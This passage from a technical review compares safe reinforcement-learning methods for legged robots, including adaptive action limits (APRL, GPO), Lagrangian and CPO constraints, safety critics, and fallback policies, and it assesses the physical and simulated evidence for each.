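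|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.09 |
| 50 seconds | 0.53 |
| 250 seconds | 0.91 |

If false alarms occurred on 1% of steps, or once every five seconds, the robot could move less than it could at the start of training. Even a threshold of three standard deviations above the average error may be too low. If the errors followed a bell curve, chance alone would cause a surprise about every 37 seconds and keep the limit below about 0.44.

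The problem may partly correct itself, because small movements are usually easier to predict than large ones. As the limit shrinks, so do the prediction errors, and surprises become rarer. But sensor noise remains even when the robot stands still, so the threshold has to be above that noise.

### Predictable dangers

A familiar situation can also be dangerous. After a robot has tipped over the same way fifty times, the dynamics model may predict the next fall accurately. The growth rule doesn't count falls, so the limit keeps widening as long as the predictions are good. In APRL, only the critic can learn, through the reward, that falling is bad. Smith and colleagues warn that the remaining falls could matter more on larger robots.

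Designers can tie a limit directly to the harm they want to prevent. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) does this for a robot arm that plugs industrial connectors together. Its force limit depends on the contact force that the arm measures:

$$F_{\text{lim}} = \alpha(|F_{\text{meas}}|)\,F_{\max}$$

The factor $\alpha$ is 1 when the arm touches nothing and decreases as the contact force rises. The arm can move freely through the air but has to push more gently once it meets resistance, whether or not the contact was predictable. The limit applies directly to the command, so it takes effect without further training. Scaling by force works because force is closely related to the damage the designers want to avoid. A walking robot has no equally simple way to measure an approaching fall.

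### Robots that cannot stand still

APRL depends on small movements being safe. *SLowRL*, which fine-tunes policies trained in a simulator, objects that this holds only for *statically stable* robots, which stay upright without moving. A four-legged robot in a standing pose is usually stable in this sense, but a two-legged robot with small feet has to keep correcting its balance, so APRL's assumption would not hold for it.

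Shrinking the limit after a surprise could make a robot of this kind fall, because it may need a long, fast step to stay up just when APRL discourages one. A body that balances 0.8 metres above its foot behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum, so a small lean doubles about every 0.2 seconds, or four control steps at 20 Hz.

The objection partly applies to four-legged robots too. A trotting robot stands on only two feet at a time, so a push during a fast trot may also require a large step. Because the penalty changes the policy slowly, the robot may still be able to take that step just after the first surprise, but it may have learned not to after a long series of them.

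### Growing Policy Optimization

Liao and colleagues also enlarge the range of actions during training. Their method, Growing Policy Optimization (GPO), converts the policy's output $a$ into the action that the robot carries out:

$$\tilde a = \beta_t \tanh\left(\frac{a}{\beta_t}\right)$$

$\tanh$ leaves small values almost unchanged and flattens large ones, so the action always stays between $-\beta_t$ and $\beta_t$. Unlike clipping, it still provides a nonzero gradient for adjusting the policy when an action is near the limit.

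The range follows a *Gompertz curve*, an S-shaped curve that biologists use to describe growth:

$$\beta_t = a_{\text{limit}}\; e^{-e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

With the published values, $k = 0.00003$ and $t_0 = 24{,}000$, the range starts at 13% of its maximum, reaches 37% at $t_0$ and passes 70% at about $t = 60{,}000$. The maximum for the four-legged robot is 32, so a policy output of 20 produces an action of about 4 at the start and about 18 once the range reaches its maximum.

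| | APRL | GPO |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy controls | Joint targets | Motor torques |
| How the limit works | Penalty during policy training | Smooth compression of every action |
| Growth | Linear between surprises | Fixed S-shaped curve |
| Response to surprise | Limit shrinks by 10% | None |
| Learning algorithm | Off-policy, with a replay buffer | PPO |
| Where the robot trains | On hardware | In simulation |

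GPO's range never shrinks, so it offers no protection if the floor or the robot changes. This protection isn't needed during training, which takes place in a simulator. PPO suits a changing range because it discards old data. In a replay buffer, the same policy output would correspond to different movements depending on when it was stored.

Liao and colleagues give a mathematical argument for starting with a narrow range. The algorithm estimates how to improve the policy from random samples, so each estimate contains noise. They prove an upper bound on the variance of that noise that is proportional to $\beta_t^2$, so halving the range cuts the bound to a quarter. The proof assumes that the policy's outputs stay within half the current range. They checked this assumption for trained policies with the full range, but outputs are most likely to exceed half the range early in training, when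 the range is narrow.

They then ran the simulator-trained policies on a Unitree Go2. With the GPO policy, the robot recovered from sideways pushes, crossed difficult terrain and withstood downward pushes in all ten trials of each test. With a policy trained using ordinary PPO, it never recovered from the sideways pushes, crossed the terrain in two trials and withstood the downward pushes in four. These results concern the finished policy and don't show how safely a physical robot could learn with GPO.

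The wider range may not explain the whole improvement. GPO's reward formula multiplies the commanded speed by the same growth factor, so at first a command of 1 metre per second counts as only 0.13 metres per second. The robot therefore starts with an easier task as well as a narrower range, while in ordinary PPO the factor is 1 throughout.

*SATA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project by some of the same researchers, used the same curve to raise the torque limit of a simulated Go2 from a base of 7.05 newton-metres towards 23.5. The robot walked stably at 0.7 metres per second but not at 1.5 without growth, and reached 2.0 with it, faster than any command during training. But *SATA* also raised the control rate from 100 towards 200 Hz and changed the rewards on the same schedule, so the test cannot isolate the effect of the torque limit.

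Linear growth did worst of the curves that Liao and colleagues compared in testing GPO, which appears to count against APRL's linear schedule. They attribute the result to linear growth's constant rate. If all their published constants use the same unit of time, however, the linear schedule allowed the full action range by step 3,000, when the Gompertz curve had reached only about 15%. It may then have failed because it grew too early, and a slower linear schedule might have done better.

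## What adaptive limits achieved on a real quadruped

Smith and colleagues compared APRL with fixed action limits on a physical Unitree Go1. With each method, the robot trained from scratch for 80,000 steps on flat mats, which took roughly 80 minutes. Its task was to walk forward as fast as possible without falling.

With fixed limits, the robot learned faster at first but soon stopped improving, and its highest average speed was 0.44 metres per second. With APRL, it also began to walk almost immediately and later reached 0.62 metres per second, about 1.4 times as fast. A team that needs only a slow walk after a short session may therefore do better with fixed limits.

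With fixed limits, the robot dragged its feet and slid across the floor, whereas with APRL it stepped with its front legs and pushed with its back legs, in a gait rather like a horse's canter.

The team could not measure how the physical robot would perform without limits, because it moved too violently for them to collect usable data.

The published code, *APRL*, includes an example command for training the physical robot. It raises the action limit from 0.35 to 0.6 over 30,000 steps (25 minutes), where 1 is presumably a joint's full range. It sets the surprise threshold to 1.5 and the replay ratio to 20, and stops training after 40,000 steps, half as many as in the paper's experiment.

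APRL still requires the designer to choose a final limit, although the policy can exceed it if the critic's estimates outweigh the penalty. With these settings, the limit also recovers slowly from a surprise. Once it has reached 0.6, one surprise cuts it to 0.54, and growing back takes another 25 minutes.

### Why the baseline was faster than the original system

The baseline uses the fixed limits from *A Walk in the Park*, yet Smith and colleagues put the original system's top speed below 0.1 metres per second. The two speeds come from different experiments. The original robot, a Unitree A1, trained for a quarter as long and received no extra reward for exceeding its target speed, whereas the baseline Go1 had to walk as fast as it could and estimated its speed with a camera.

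The target speed may have mattered too. The example command in *APRL* sets the target to 1.5 metres per second, more than twice the speed the robot reached, so the robot could probably always get more reward by moving faster.

Comparing APRL's 0.62 with 0.44 is fairer than comparing it with less than 0.1, because the robot, the floor and the number of steps were the same. The second comparison would suggest that APRL made the robot more than six times faster, but most of that gain would come from changes that the baseline shares.

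### Mattress, ramp, grass and a frozen joint

The team then tested the trained policies in four situations the robot had not encountered in training. They ran each test at least three times, first without further training and then after APRL had trained for 3,000 more steps (two and a half minutes at 20 Hz) in the new situation.

| Test | Difficulty | APRL before further training | APRL after 3,000 more steps | Time to finish the path |
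|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress | Feet sink into 5 cm of memory foam | Faster than fixed limits | Faster still | Almost 4 times faster than fixed limits |
| Ramp | Slippery 5-degree slope | Faster than fixed limits | About the same as before | Twice as fast as fixed limits |
| Grass | Uneven mud under the grass | Faster than fixed limits | Faster still | Twice as fast as fixed limits |
| Frozen joint | Right rear thigh joint cannot move | Slower than fixed limits | Caught up | Not measured |

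On the three new surfaces, before any further training, the robot walked about twice as fast on average with the APRL policy as with the fixed-limit policy, and it fell less often. Smith and colleagues give only ratios in the text and plot the individual speeds and fall counts in charts. The finish times reflect more than walking speed, since a robot also loses time when it falls or wanders off the path. When it strayed too far, someone put it back.

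The first round of tests measured the gait that each method had produced. APRL's surprise rule played no part in these tests, because it changes a penalty that affects the policy only during training. The gaits explain much of the difference on the mattress, where the robot with fixed limits tried to slide its feet and slowed down badly, while the robot trained with APRL lifted its feet higher.

The surprise rule could affect the second round, when training resumed, but the limit had little time to grow. On the schedule in the example command, a limit that a surprise has cut from 0.6 to 0.54 regains only 0.006 in 3,000 steps. The improvement on the mattress and the grass therefore probably came from the new data rather than from greater freedom to move.

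The policy had very few records from the new situation to learn from. If the replay buffer still held all 80,000 records from the mats and the software sampled evenly, the new records made up less than 4% of each batch, even at the end. This makes the quick improvement more impressive, and suggests that sampling new records more often might speed it up further.

### Why fixed limits did better with the frozen joint

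When the researchers froze the right rear thigh joint, the fixed-limit policy did much better at first. Smith and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason is that a gait that makes fuller use of the body can be more vulnerable when part of the body fails. The APRL gait pushed the robot forward with its back legs, so it lost an important source of thrust. The fixed-limit gait used small sliding movements and probably depended less on any one joint.

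After 3,000 more training steps, the APRL policy closed the gap. The paper discusses further training only for APRL, so it does not show whether the fixed-limit policy would also have improved. It also gives no finish times or fall counts for this test, so it is unclear how often the robot fell while adapting.

Other research supports the idea that a robot can relearn how to walk after damage. Domberg and Schildbach halved the gear ratio of a randomly chosen joint on a simulated two-legged walker after 5,000 steps. The walker repeatedly lost its balance, and the software detected the change and resumed training. The walker learned to walk again, but it still tripped occasionally, so its average reward over ten runs was slightly lower than before.

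*Growable and Interpretable Neural Control with Online Continual Learning* (2025) tested relearning on a physical six-legged robot. The robot learned to walk on level ground and on a 10-degree slope, and then did so again with a faulty leg motor. Each new skill took about 10 to 20 minutes. This result may not carry over to four-legged robots, which have fewer legs to stand on when one stops working.

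Engineers can also train a policy to handle damage before it happens. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) distinguishes a locked joint, which cannot move, from an unpowered joint, which swings freely. Of these two failures, APRL's test covers only the locked joint. The 2026 paper trains a policy for power loss and tests it on Kyon, a 68-kilogram four-legged robot, on flat ground. Such a policy can respond as soon as the motor fails, without a practice period in which a heavy robot might fall. But it prepares the robot only for the kinds of damage its designers anticipated.

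### Which parts of APRL matter in simulation

Smith and colleagues used simulation for comparisons that would have been too destructive or too slow on the physical robot. They trained each version five times with different random starting conditions.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full joint range, no penalty | Highest performance in the end, but many more falls than APRL |
| Fixed limits | Fastest start, then stuck at about 0.5 m/s |
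| APRL | Close to the performance of the full range, with far fewer falls |
| Steady growth, no surprise rule | Too many falls for a physical robot |
| APRL with clipping instead of a penalty | Even more falls |
| Squared action penalty in the reward | High return without walking forward |
| Critic that predicts falls | Learned too slowly to prevent the early falls |

The version without the surprise rule shows that cutting the limit reduces falls, but not necessarily that the cuts have to follow surprises. Every cut also lowers the average limit, so APRL gives the robot less freedom than steady growth does over the same number of steps. A slower steady schedule might have prevented many of the same falls. Researchers could test this by recording how the limit changed in an APRL run and imposing the same sequence on a new run, where the cuts would no longer coincide with surprises.

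*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* gives some independent support for the result on clipping. It reports that clipping a robot arm's actions to keep its movements small made training worse and could cause training to collapse. The paper attributes this to the abrupt change in the policy's effect at the limit. But fixed clipping is not always harmful, since Bohlinger and colleagues' robot learned to walk quickly with joint targets clipped at a constant distance from the standing pose. Clipping may be risky in APRL because the boundary moves during training.

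Penalising large actions in the reward failed because the robot could avoid the penalty by barely moving. Reward penalties can work if they target something more specific. In simulation, Bohlinger and colleagues penalised turning, tilting and high torque, and the robot fell half as often as with the speed reward alone.

The critic that predicts falls follows an approach that Sehoon Ha and others used in 2020 on a robot with fewer joints. On the simulated Go1, the critic needed tens of thousands of steps before its predictions became reliable. At 20 Hz, even 20,000 steps take almost 17 minutes, and the most dangerous exploration happens before then.

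This critic's results also varied widely with the network's random starting weights. Smith and colleagues excluded one diverged run from the comparison to make the chart clearer, so the average overstates the critic's reliability.

### One robot and an unknown number of training runs

The paper does not state how many times the physical robot trained with each method. The repeated tests measure how consistently the robot walks with a finished policy, so they cannot show whether a second training run would produce an equally good policy.

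If the two methods were equally good and each had one physical training run, APRL would still be faster half the time, though a gap as large as 0.18 metres per second would be less likely. With three runs each, the chance of every APRL run beating every run of the other method would be only 1 in 20.

APRL also beat fixed limits across five simulated runs, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Each method's physical speed was close to its simulated speed. The evidence that APRL raises the final speed on flat ground is therefore fairly good. The evidence from the mattress, ramp, grass and frozen-joint tests is weaker because the paper includes no simulated versions of them.

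Larger physical studies are possible. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three different robots. Some widely used default settings turned out to be harmful, which is hard to detect with only one or two runs per setting.

The evidence on safety is also mostly indirect. The paper compares falls during training only in simulation, and on the physical robot it counts falls in the tests after training. Training without any limits failed, so some restraint was necessary, but the physical experiments do not show whether APRL caused more or fewer training falls than fixed limits did.

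Smith and colleagues state that APRL is not a proper safety mechanism, because it reduces falls but does not aim to prevent all of them. The Go1 is small enough for occasional falls to be acceptable. They also note that the robot cannot see the ground ahead, though adding vision might require more data, and that its gait is still worse than the best gaits from simulation.

### Faster robots since APRL

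No other team appears to have published a replication of the APRL experiments. Later papers cite the method but test something else. *SLowRL*, for example, criticises APRL's reliance on a stable standing pose but compares its own method with versions of PPO.

Two later projects trained robots to move faster, using less data. In the first, *Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data*, Levy, Westenbroek and Fridovich-Keil (2024) used the same model of robot, a Go1. They trained it from scratch to an average speed of 0.98 metres per second on hard ground. In a separate run on memory foam, it reached 0.53 metres per second.

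| Method | Robot | Motion during training | Speed on a hard or flat floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits (Smith and colleagues) | Go1 | 67 min | 0.44 m/s |
| APRL (Smith and colleagues) | Go1 | 67 min | 0.62 m/s |
| Partly learned dynamics model (Levy and colleagues) | Go1 | 3 min | 0.98 m/s |
| CrossQ, fixed limits (Bohlinger and colleagues) | HoneyBadger | 8 min | 0.85 m/s at its peak |

Levy and colleagues saved data by building known physics into the dynamics model:

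$$M(q)\,\ddot{q} + C(q,\dot{q}) + G(q) = B\,\tau + \tau^e$$

The left side covers the effects of the robot's mass, its motion and gravity. On the right, $B\tau$ is the effect of the motors and $\tau^e$ is the effect of everything else, mainly the ground pushing on the feet and friction in the joints. The engineers can calculate every term except $\tau^e$ from the robot's design and its commands, so the neural networks only have to learn $\tau^e$.

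As another precaution, the researchers confined random exploration to this model, and the physical robot always carried out the policy's average action. When they added noise to the physical robot's actions, its behaviour became unacceptably erratic. Even without noise, the robot fell often in the first minute and a half of training, because an untrained policy is dangerous.

Levy and colleagues gave their robot a ready-made stepping rhythm, ran the policy at 100 Hz and measured its speed with a motion-capture system, so the higher speed does not show that a learned model is better than adaptive limits. The 3 minutes also exclude the computing time between ten-second periods of movement.

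Their robot also had fixed limits, but on its foot positions. The policy could move each foot up to 15 centimetres forwards or backwards from its normal position, and each gait cycle took half a second. If each foot spends half the cycle on the ground, it can push the body 30 centimetres in a quarter of a second, which caps the speed at about 1.2 metres per second. The robot came close to this cap. Fixed limits can therefore allow a fast gait if they leave room for long strides.

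The HoneyBadger also had fixed limits when it reached 0.85 metres per second, but that was the highest speed in the evaluation, whereas APRL's 0.62 was an average. Bohlinger and colleagues describe the gaits in earlier work as crawling, which describes the original A1 better than the Go1 trained with APRL. They used a quarter as many steps as APRL, but with a different robot and learning algorithm.

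Neither project repeated APRL's tests of what happens when a trained robot meets a new surface or loses the use of a joint. Levy and colleagues trained separately on hard ground and on foam, and they acknowledge that their model cannot anticipate a change of surface.

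## Predicting and penalising actions that lead to falls

APRL discourages large movements whether or not they lead to falls. Other methods target falls directly. The designer defines what counts as a failure, and the robot learns from experience which actions lead to it.

### A budget for failure

The formal framework for a budget $d$ on the expected cost of failure is the *constrained Markov decision process*. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, discount future costs in the same way as future rewards:

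$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

The cost $c$ can penalise a fall or its warning signs. *LOCU* (2026), which trains policies for the two-legged Cassie and the four-legged Laikago, assigns a cost of 1 to each step in which the body tilts beyond a threshold and a separate cost of 1 to each step in which its centre of mass is too low. Each cost has its own budget.

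Discounting weakens the limit on late falls. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall after 100 steps counts as only 0.37 of a fall, so a limit of 0.1 would allow a robot to fall at that point in 27% of its episodes.

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, but the right size is hard to guess. Achiam and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged "ant" for running in a circle wider than the permitted area. The ant left the area very often when the penalty weight was 1, but with a weight of 5 it stayed inside and never learned to earn any reward.

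### The Lagrangian

An algorithm can search for the weight during training. It combines the return and the constraint into one formula, the *Lagrangian*, with an adjustable weight $\lambda \ge 0$ called the *multiplier*:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

Training changes the policy to raise $L$ and the multiplier to lower it. If a policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive, and a large enough $\lambda$ can make $L$ as low as you like. If the policy stays within the budget, the lowest possible value of $L$ is $J(\pi)$, at $\lambda = 0$. The policy with the highest worst-case $L$ is therefore the one with the highest return among those that meet the constraint.

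In practice, the algorithm alternates between small changes to each. The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_C - d)$, so a downhill step of size $\eta$ gives

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr)$$

Suppose each fall counts as 1, without discounting, and the budget is 0.1 falls per episode. The robot has fallen in 8 of the last 20 episodes, so $J_C$ is 0.4. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\eta = 5$, the new multiplier is $2 + 5 \times (0.4 - 0.1) = 3.5$. Suppose also that a longer stride adds 0.6 to the expected return but raises the chance of a fall by 0.2. Before the update, the stride was worth $0.6 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.2$, so training encouraged it, but it is now worth $0.6 - 3.5 \times 0.2 = -0.1$, so training discourages it.

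*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for breaking the constraint. This penalty adjusts slowly. If the robot stopped falling altogether, each update would lower $\lambda$ by only 0.5, and the policy would remain overcautious for several updates. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which a penalty that is too small leads to violations and the correction then overshoots. One remedy is to base the penalty also on the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduced the oscillation further by estimating disturbances and compensating for them, but only in simulation.

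### Falls before the constraint holds

The multiplier usually starts at zero, so the first falls carry no extra penalty. Achiam and colleagues point out that this kind of training guarantees only that the policy it converges to will meet the constraint. In one simulation, their ant stayed roughly within its budget for about 350 updates, until it learned to run and its costs rose faster than the multiplier. On a simpler task, a starting multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations but greatly reduced the return.

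A robot can therefore end training with a good policy after many failures. If it falls in half of its first 200 episodes and in 5% of the next 800, it ends training well within a budget of 0.1. By then it has fallen 140 times, which takes up 17.5 minutes at 7.5 seconds per fall.

*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) cites violation counts from earlier work on four-legged robots. One constrained method led to about 1,300 violations per 1,000 episodes, another led to 960, and a third, which gave more weight to high-penalty actions, led to 300.

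### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep every policy close to the budget during training. CPO calculates a new multiplier for each update, so the multiplier has no backlog to work through. From data collected with the current policy $\pi_k$, it estimates how a new policy would change the return and the cost. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated return that satisfies

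$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_C(s,a)\bigr] \le d, \qquad D(\pi,\pi_k) \le \delta$$

The *cost advantage* $A_C$ is the extra cost expected from an action compared with the policy's usual choice. The second condition limits the distance $D$ between the old and new policies, because the estimates are reliable only when the two are similar. If no policy satisfies both conditions, CPO uses that update only to reduce the cost.

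The paper proves that the new policy's cost is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the new policy's largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If the new policy raises the chance of a fall by 0.01 in a single state, the bound permits 14 falls per episode above the budget, although an episode that ends with a fall can contain only one. The theorem is correct but gives a walking robot no useful protection at these settings.

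In the experiments, CPO did much better than this bound guarantees. It kept costs close to the limit, while the gradually adjusted multiplier often overshot or undershot it. But all the robots were simulated, and the constraints covered leaving an area or touching "bombs" rather than falling. CPO is also on-policy, so a robot learning on its own hardware would have to collect new data for every update, which is slow.

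### How a safety critic learns

To penalise a dangerous action before the fall, the policy needs an estimate of what will follow. A *safety critic* $Q_C(s,a)$ learns this in the same way as the ordinary critic learns the return. If a fall costs 1 and ends the episode, the training target is

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the action ends in a fall} \\ \gamma\, Q_C(s',a') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

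With $\gamma$ close to 1, $Q_C$ is roughly the probability that the robot will eventually fall.

Falls make up very little of the training data. Bohlinger and colleagues recorded 15 falls in a CrossQ session of 20,000 steps, so only 0.075% of its records would have contained a fall. With 256 records in each batch, fewer than one batch in five would have included one.

The cause of a fall also lies several control steps earlier. Suppose a bad foothold tips the robot over half a second later, or ten steps at 20 Hz. The first update on the fall raises the estimated danger of the last action only. The increase then has to pass back through nine more records to reach the foothold, and one fall is not enough to identify which of the ten actions caused it. This delay helps explain why the safety critic that Smith and colleagues tested in simulation learned too slowly to prevent the early falls.

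In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) shorten this process by labelling every recorded state according to whether the robot fails within a fixed number of steps. They also store dangerous records separately and draw a fixed share of each batch from them, because the critic can otherwise forget what it learned from earlier falls as the robot improves and falls become rare. In simulation, a four-legged robot with this critic coped better with pushes and changes of terrain than one trained with ordinary PPO. Looking further ahead gave earlier warning but made the critic harder to train and sometimes too cautious.

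*SAC-Loco* (2025) collects the states from the 150 steps before each failure, restarts the robot in each one and records whether a recovery policy can save it. The critic learns from these results which states are recoverable. This method does not suit training on hardware, because only a simulator can restart a robot in the middle of a fall.

### Learning to walk with little human help

Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, avoided some of the shortage of data by constraining tilt instead of falls. Their robot, a 7-kilogram Minitaur with four legs and eight motors, received a safety score at every step:

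$$f_s = \min\bigl(15^\circ - |\text{pitch}|,\; 30^\circ - |\text{roll}|\bigr)$$

The score is 5 degrees if the robot pitches forward by 10 degrees without rolling, and −5 degrees if it pitches by 20. The safety critic can therefore learn from near misses and even from ordinary steps. SAC trained the policy to maximise $Q + \lambda S$, where $S$ is the safety critic's estimate of future scores, and $\lambda$ rose when the average score was negative.

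A robot can fall even when this average satisfies the constraint. For example, a robot that pitches by 5 degrees for nine steps and by 60 degrees on the tenth has an average score of only 4.5 degrees.

The team's other concern was keeping the robot inside its training area. Instead of one walking task, the robot had several, such as walking forward and backward, and each had its own policy, critics and replay buffer. The reward for a task was

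$$r = \mathbf{w}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{x} + w_3\,\Delta\theta - 0.001\,|\ddot{a}|^2$$

where $\Delta\mathbf{x}$ is the robot's movement across the floor during the step, measured relative to its heading at the start of the episode, $\Delta\theta$ is the angle it turned, and the last term penalises jerky commands. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ and $w_3$ define the task. To walk forward, for example, the robot earned 1 for each metre in that direction and nothing for turning.

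Before each episode, the software located the centre of the area relative to the robot and chose the task that would move the robot towards it. If the centre was behind the robot, the robot practised walking backward. Cycling through the tasks in a fixed order would not have worked, because the robot might learn one direction faster than another and gradually drift out of the area. The method assumes that even a poor policy moves the robot slightly in the right direction, which was usually true after 10 to 20 episodes.

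If the robot still approached the edge, the software ended the episode but did not treat this as a failure. The critic's target still included the rewards the robot could have earned by continuing. Otherwise the critic would have learned that walking well towards the edge was bad.

| Surface | Training area | Steps for forward and backward | Session | Manual resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat floor | 5 × 2 m | About 120,000 | 1.5 hours | None in two runs, 2 in a third |
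| Memory-foam mattress | 1.85 × 1.3 m | 200,000 | 5.5 hours | 20 to 30 |
| Doormats with crevices | 2.4 × 2.4 m | 150,000 | 4.5 hours | 20 to 30 |

An earlier system on the flat floor needed hundreds of interventions to learn a single policy. Ha and colleagues attribute the extra resets on the mattress and doormats mainly to the smaller areas. The robot walked at 11 to 13 centimetres per second on the mattress and 15 on the doormats, where it learned to shake a trapped foot free. In a separate session on the flat floor, it also learned to turn left and right. The four policies together used 320,000 steps.

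After a fall, a hand-written controller stood the robot up, so people did not need to pick it up. Standing up took more than 12 seconds, longer than an episode. At about 50 steps per second, the 200,000 steps on the mattress amount to 67 minutes of motion, so standing up and other interruptions probably took most of the 5.5 hours. A session without human help can therefore still include many falls.

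The paper gives fall counts only for simulation, where the robot fell about 40 times with the constraint and more than 100 times without it. The robot fell less often with the best fixed penalty weight than with the learned multiplier, but finding that weight took repeated training runs, which would be impractical on a physical robot. The physical experiments did not include a version without the constraint, so they do not show how many falls the constraint prevented.

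### Critics that overestimate danger

A safety critic with little data can mistake an untried action for a safe one. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, make the error more likely to go the other way. Their critic minimises

$$\alpha\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\bigl[Q_C(s,a)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[Q_C(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(Q_C(s,a)-y\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

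The last term fits the critic to its usual target. The first term lowers the estimated danger of recorded actions and raises it for actions that the current policy would choose. These effects cancel out when the policy repeats recorded actions, but when it tries something new, the critic predicts more danger than the data alone would suggest.

The critic also screens actions before the robot carries them out. The software draws an action from the policy and accepts it only if its estimated danger is below a threshold:

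$$Q_C(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \hat V_C)$$

Here $\chi$ is the permitted failure rate and $\hat V_C$ is the rate in the previous round of training. With a discount factor of 0.99, a permitted rate of 3% and a previous rate of 1% give a threshold of 0.0002. If the previous rate was 5%, the threshold is negative and no action can pass. The software samples up to 100 actions from the policy and, if none passes, uses the one with the lowest estimate. If the policy's distribution is narrow, the sampled actions may all be similarly dangerous.

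Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of failure after each update. The deliberate overestimate offsets the kind of error that weakens CPO's bound. If the permitted rate shrinks over time, the bound on total failures grows with the square root of the number of steps, so quadrupling the number of steps only doubles the bound. But they acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold early in training, when the critic is inaccurate and the software may run out of draws.

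In five simulated tasks, including walking with a Laikago, the method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. The Laikago started with a policy that could already stand. Even with a permitted failure rate of zero, robots failed quite often at first, and the failure rate dropped below its limit only after about 500 episodes of up to 500 steps. At 20 steps per second, that could take almost three and a half hours. Some failures are unavoidable because the critic learns what failure is only from examples.

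### Constraints on physical robots since 2025

Recent work tested on hardware mostly uses constraints to improve the finished policy. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) ran a trained policy on a Unitree G1 humanoid, and *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) transferred one to a six-legged robot. Neither test shows how often a physical robot would fall while learning.

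Some researchers have also replaced the separate safety critics. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) notes that training a critic for each constraint becomes unstable as the number of constraints grows. It describes an alternative that ends an episode with some probability whenever the robot violates a limit. If the robot could still earn a return of 50, a 10% chance of termination lowers its expected return by 5, so the robot learns to avoid the violation from the ordinary critic alone.

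Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong did train a physical four-legged robot from scratch under constraints. They report that it learned to walk within an hour without a single fall. Their method, ROGER, has no safety critic and adjusts the weights directly from the robot's tilt. With estimated roll $R_1$, estimated pitch $R_2$ and a threshold $\tau$ of 0.2 radian (about 11 degrees), it calculates

$$\Delta = \min\left(\frac{R_1^2 + R_2^2}{\tau^2},\; 1\right)$$

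The speed reward has weight $1-\Delta$, and the tilt penalties share the weight $\Delta$. At a roll of 0.1 radians and a pitch of 0.05, the speed reward keeps 69% of its weight. At a roll of 0.2, its weight is zero, and training aims only to reduce the tilt. The weights change as soon as the tilt changes, whereas a multiplier may need many updates to rise from zero.

The lack of falls may be due in large part to the controller. It generated a rhythmic gait, kept the sideways hip joints fixed, and explored by varying the gait's settings once per episode instead of adding noise at every step. In a simulated comparison on a 60-kilogram Unitree B1, a carefully tuned fixed penalty also kept the robot's tilt within the limits throughout training. ROGER removes the need to tune that penalty, but the designer still has to choose the tilt threshold.

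## Handing control to a safe fallback policy

A *fallback policy* is a second, cautious policy that takes control when the learning policy seems about to cause a failure. It can act at the next step, whereas a penalty on falls takes effect only through training, so the learning policy may continue to output a dangerous movement for hundreds of updates. A fallback policy can protect the robot from the first minute of training if it can already keep the robot safe.

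### One takeover, step by step

At every step, the learning policy proposes an action. A *monitor*, a program that estimates danger, then accepts or rejects it. If the monitor accepts the action, the robot carries it out. If not, the fallback policy chooses another. A further test determines when the learning policy gets control back.

The simplest monitors check only the robot's current state, such as whether its body tilts by more than 15 degrees. They need no training, but they react only when the robot is already leaning. A monitor that checks the proposed action can stop a kick before the leg moves, but it needs a safety critic or a dynamics model to predict the kick's effect.

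Recovery is harder when the monitor reacts late. When a four-legged robot balances on two feet with its body 25 centimetres above the ground, a small lean doubles about every 0.11 seconds. If a monitor running at 20 Hz reacts one step late, the fallback policy must correct a lean almost 40% larger.

Takeovers also complicate learning. Suppose the learning policy proposes a kick and the fallback policy crouches instead. If the software records only the crouch, training never links the proposed kick to its result, and the policy may keep proposing it. The usual remedy is to record the proposed kick together with what happened after the crouch. Training then treats the fallback policy as part of the robot's physics. But if the monitor later changes and accepts the kick, the old record no longer matches what happens when the policy proposes it.

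### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, learned both the monitor and the fallback policy from data. Their monitor is a safety critic, $Q_{\text{risk}}$. The robot carries out the proposed action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) \le \varepsilon$$
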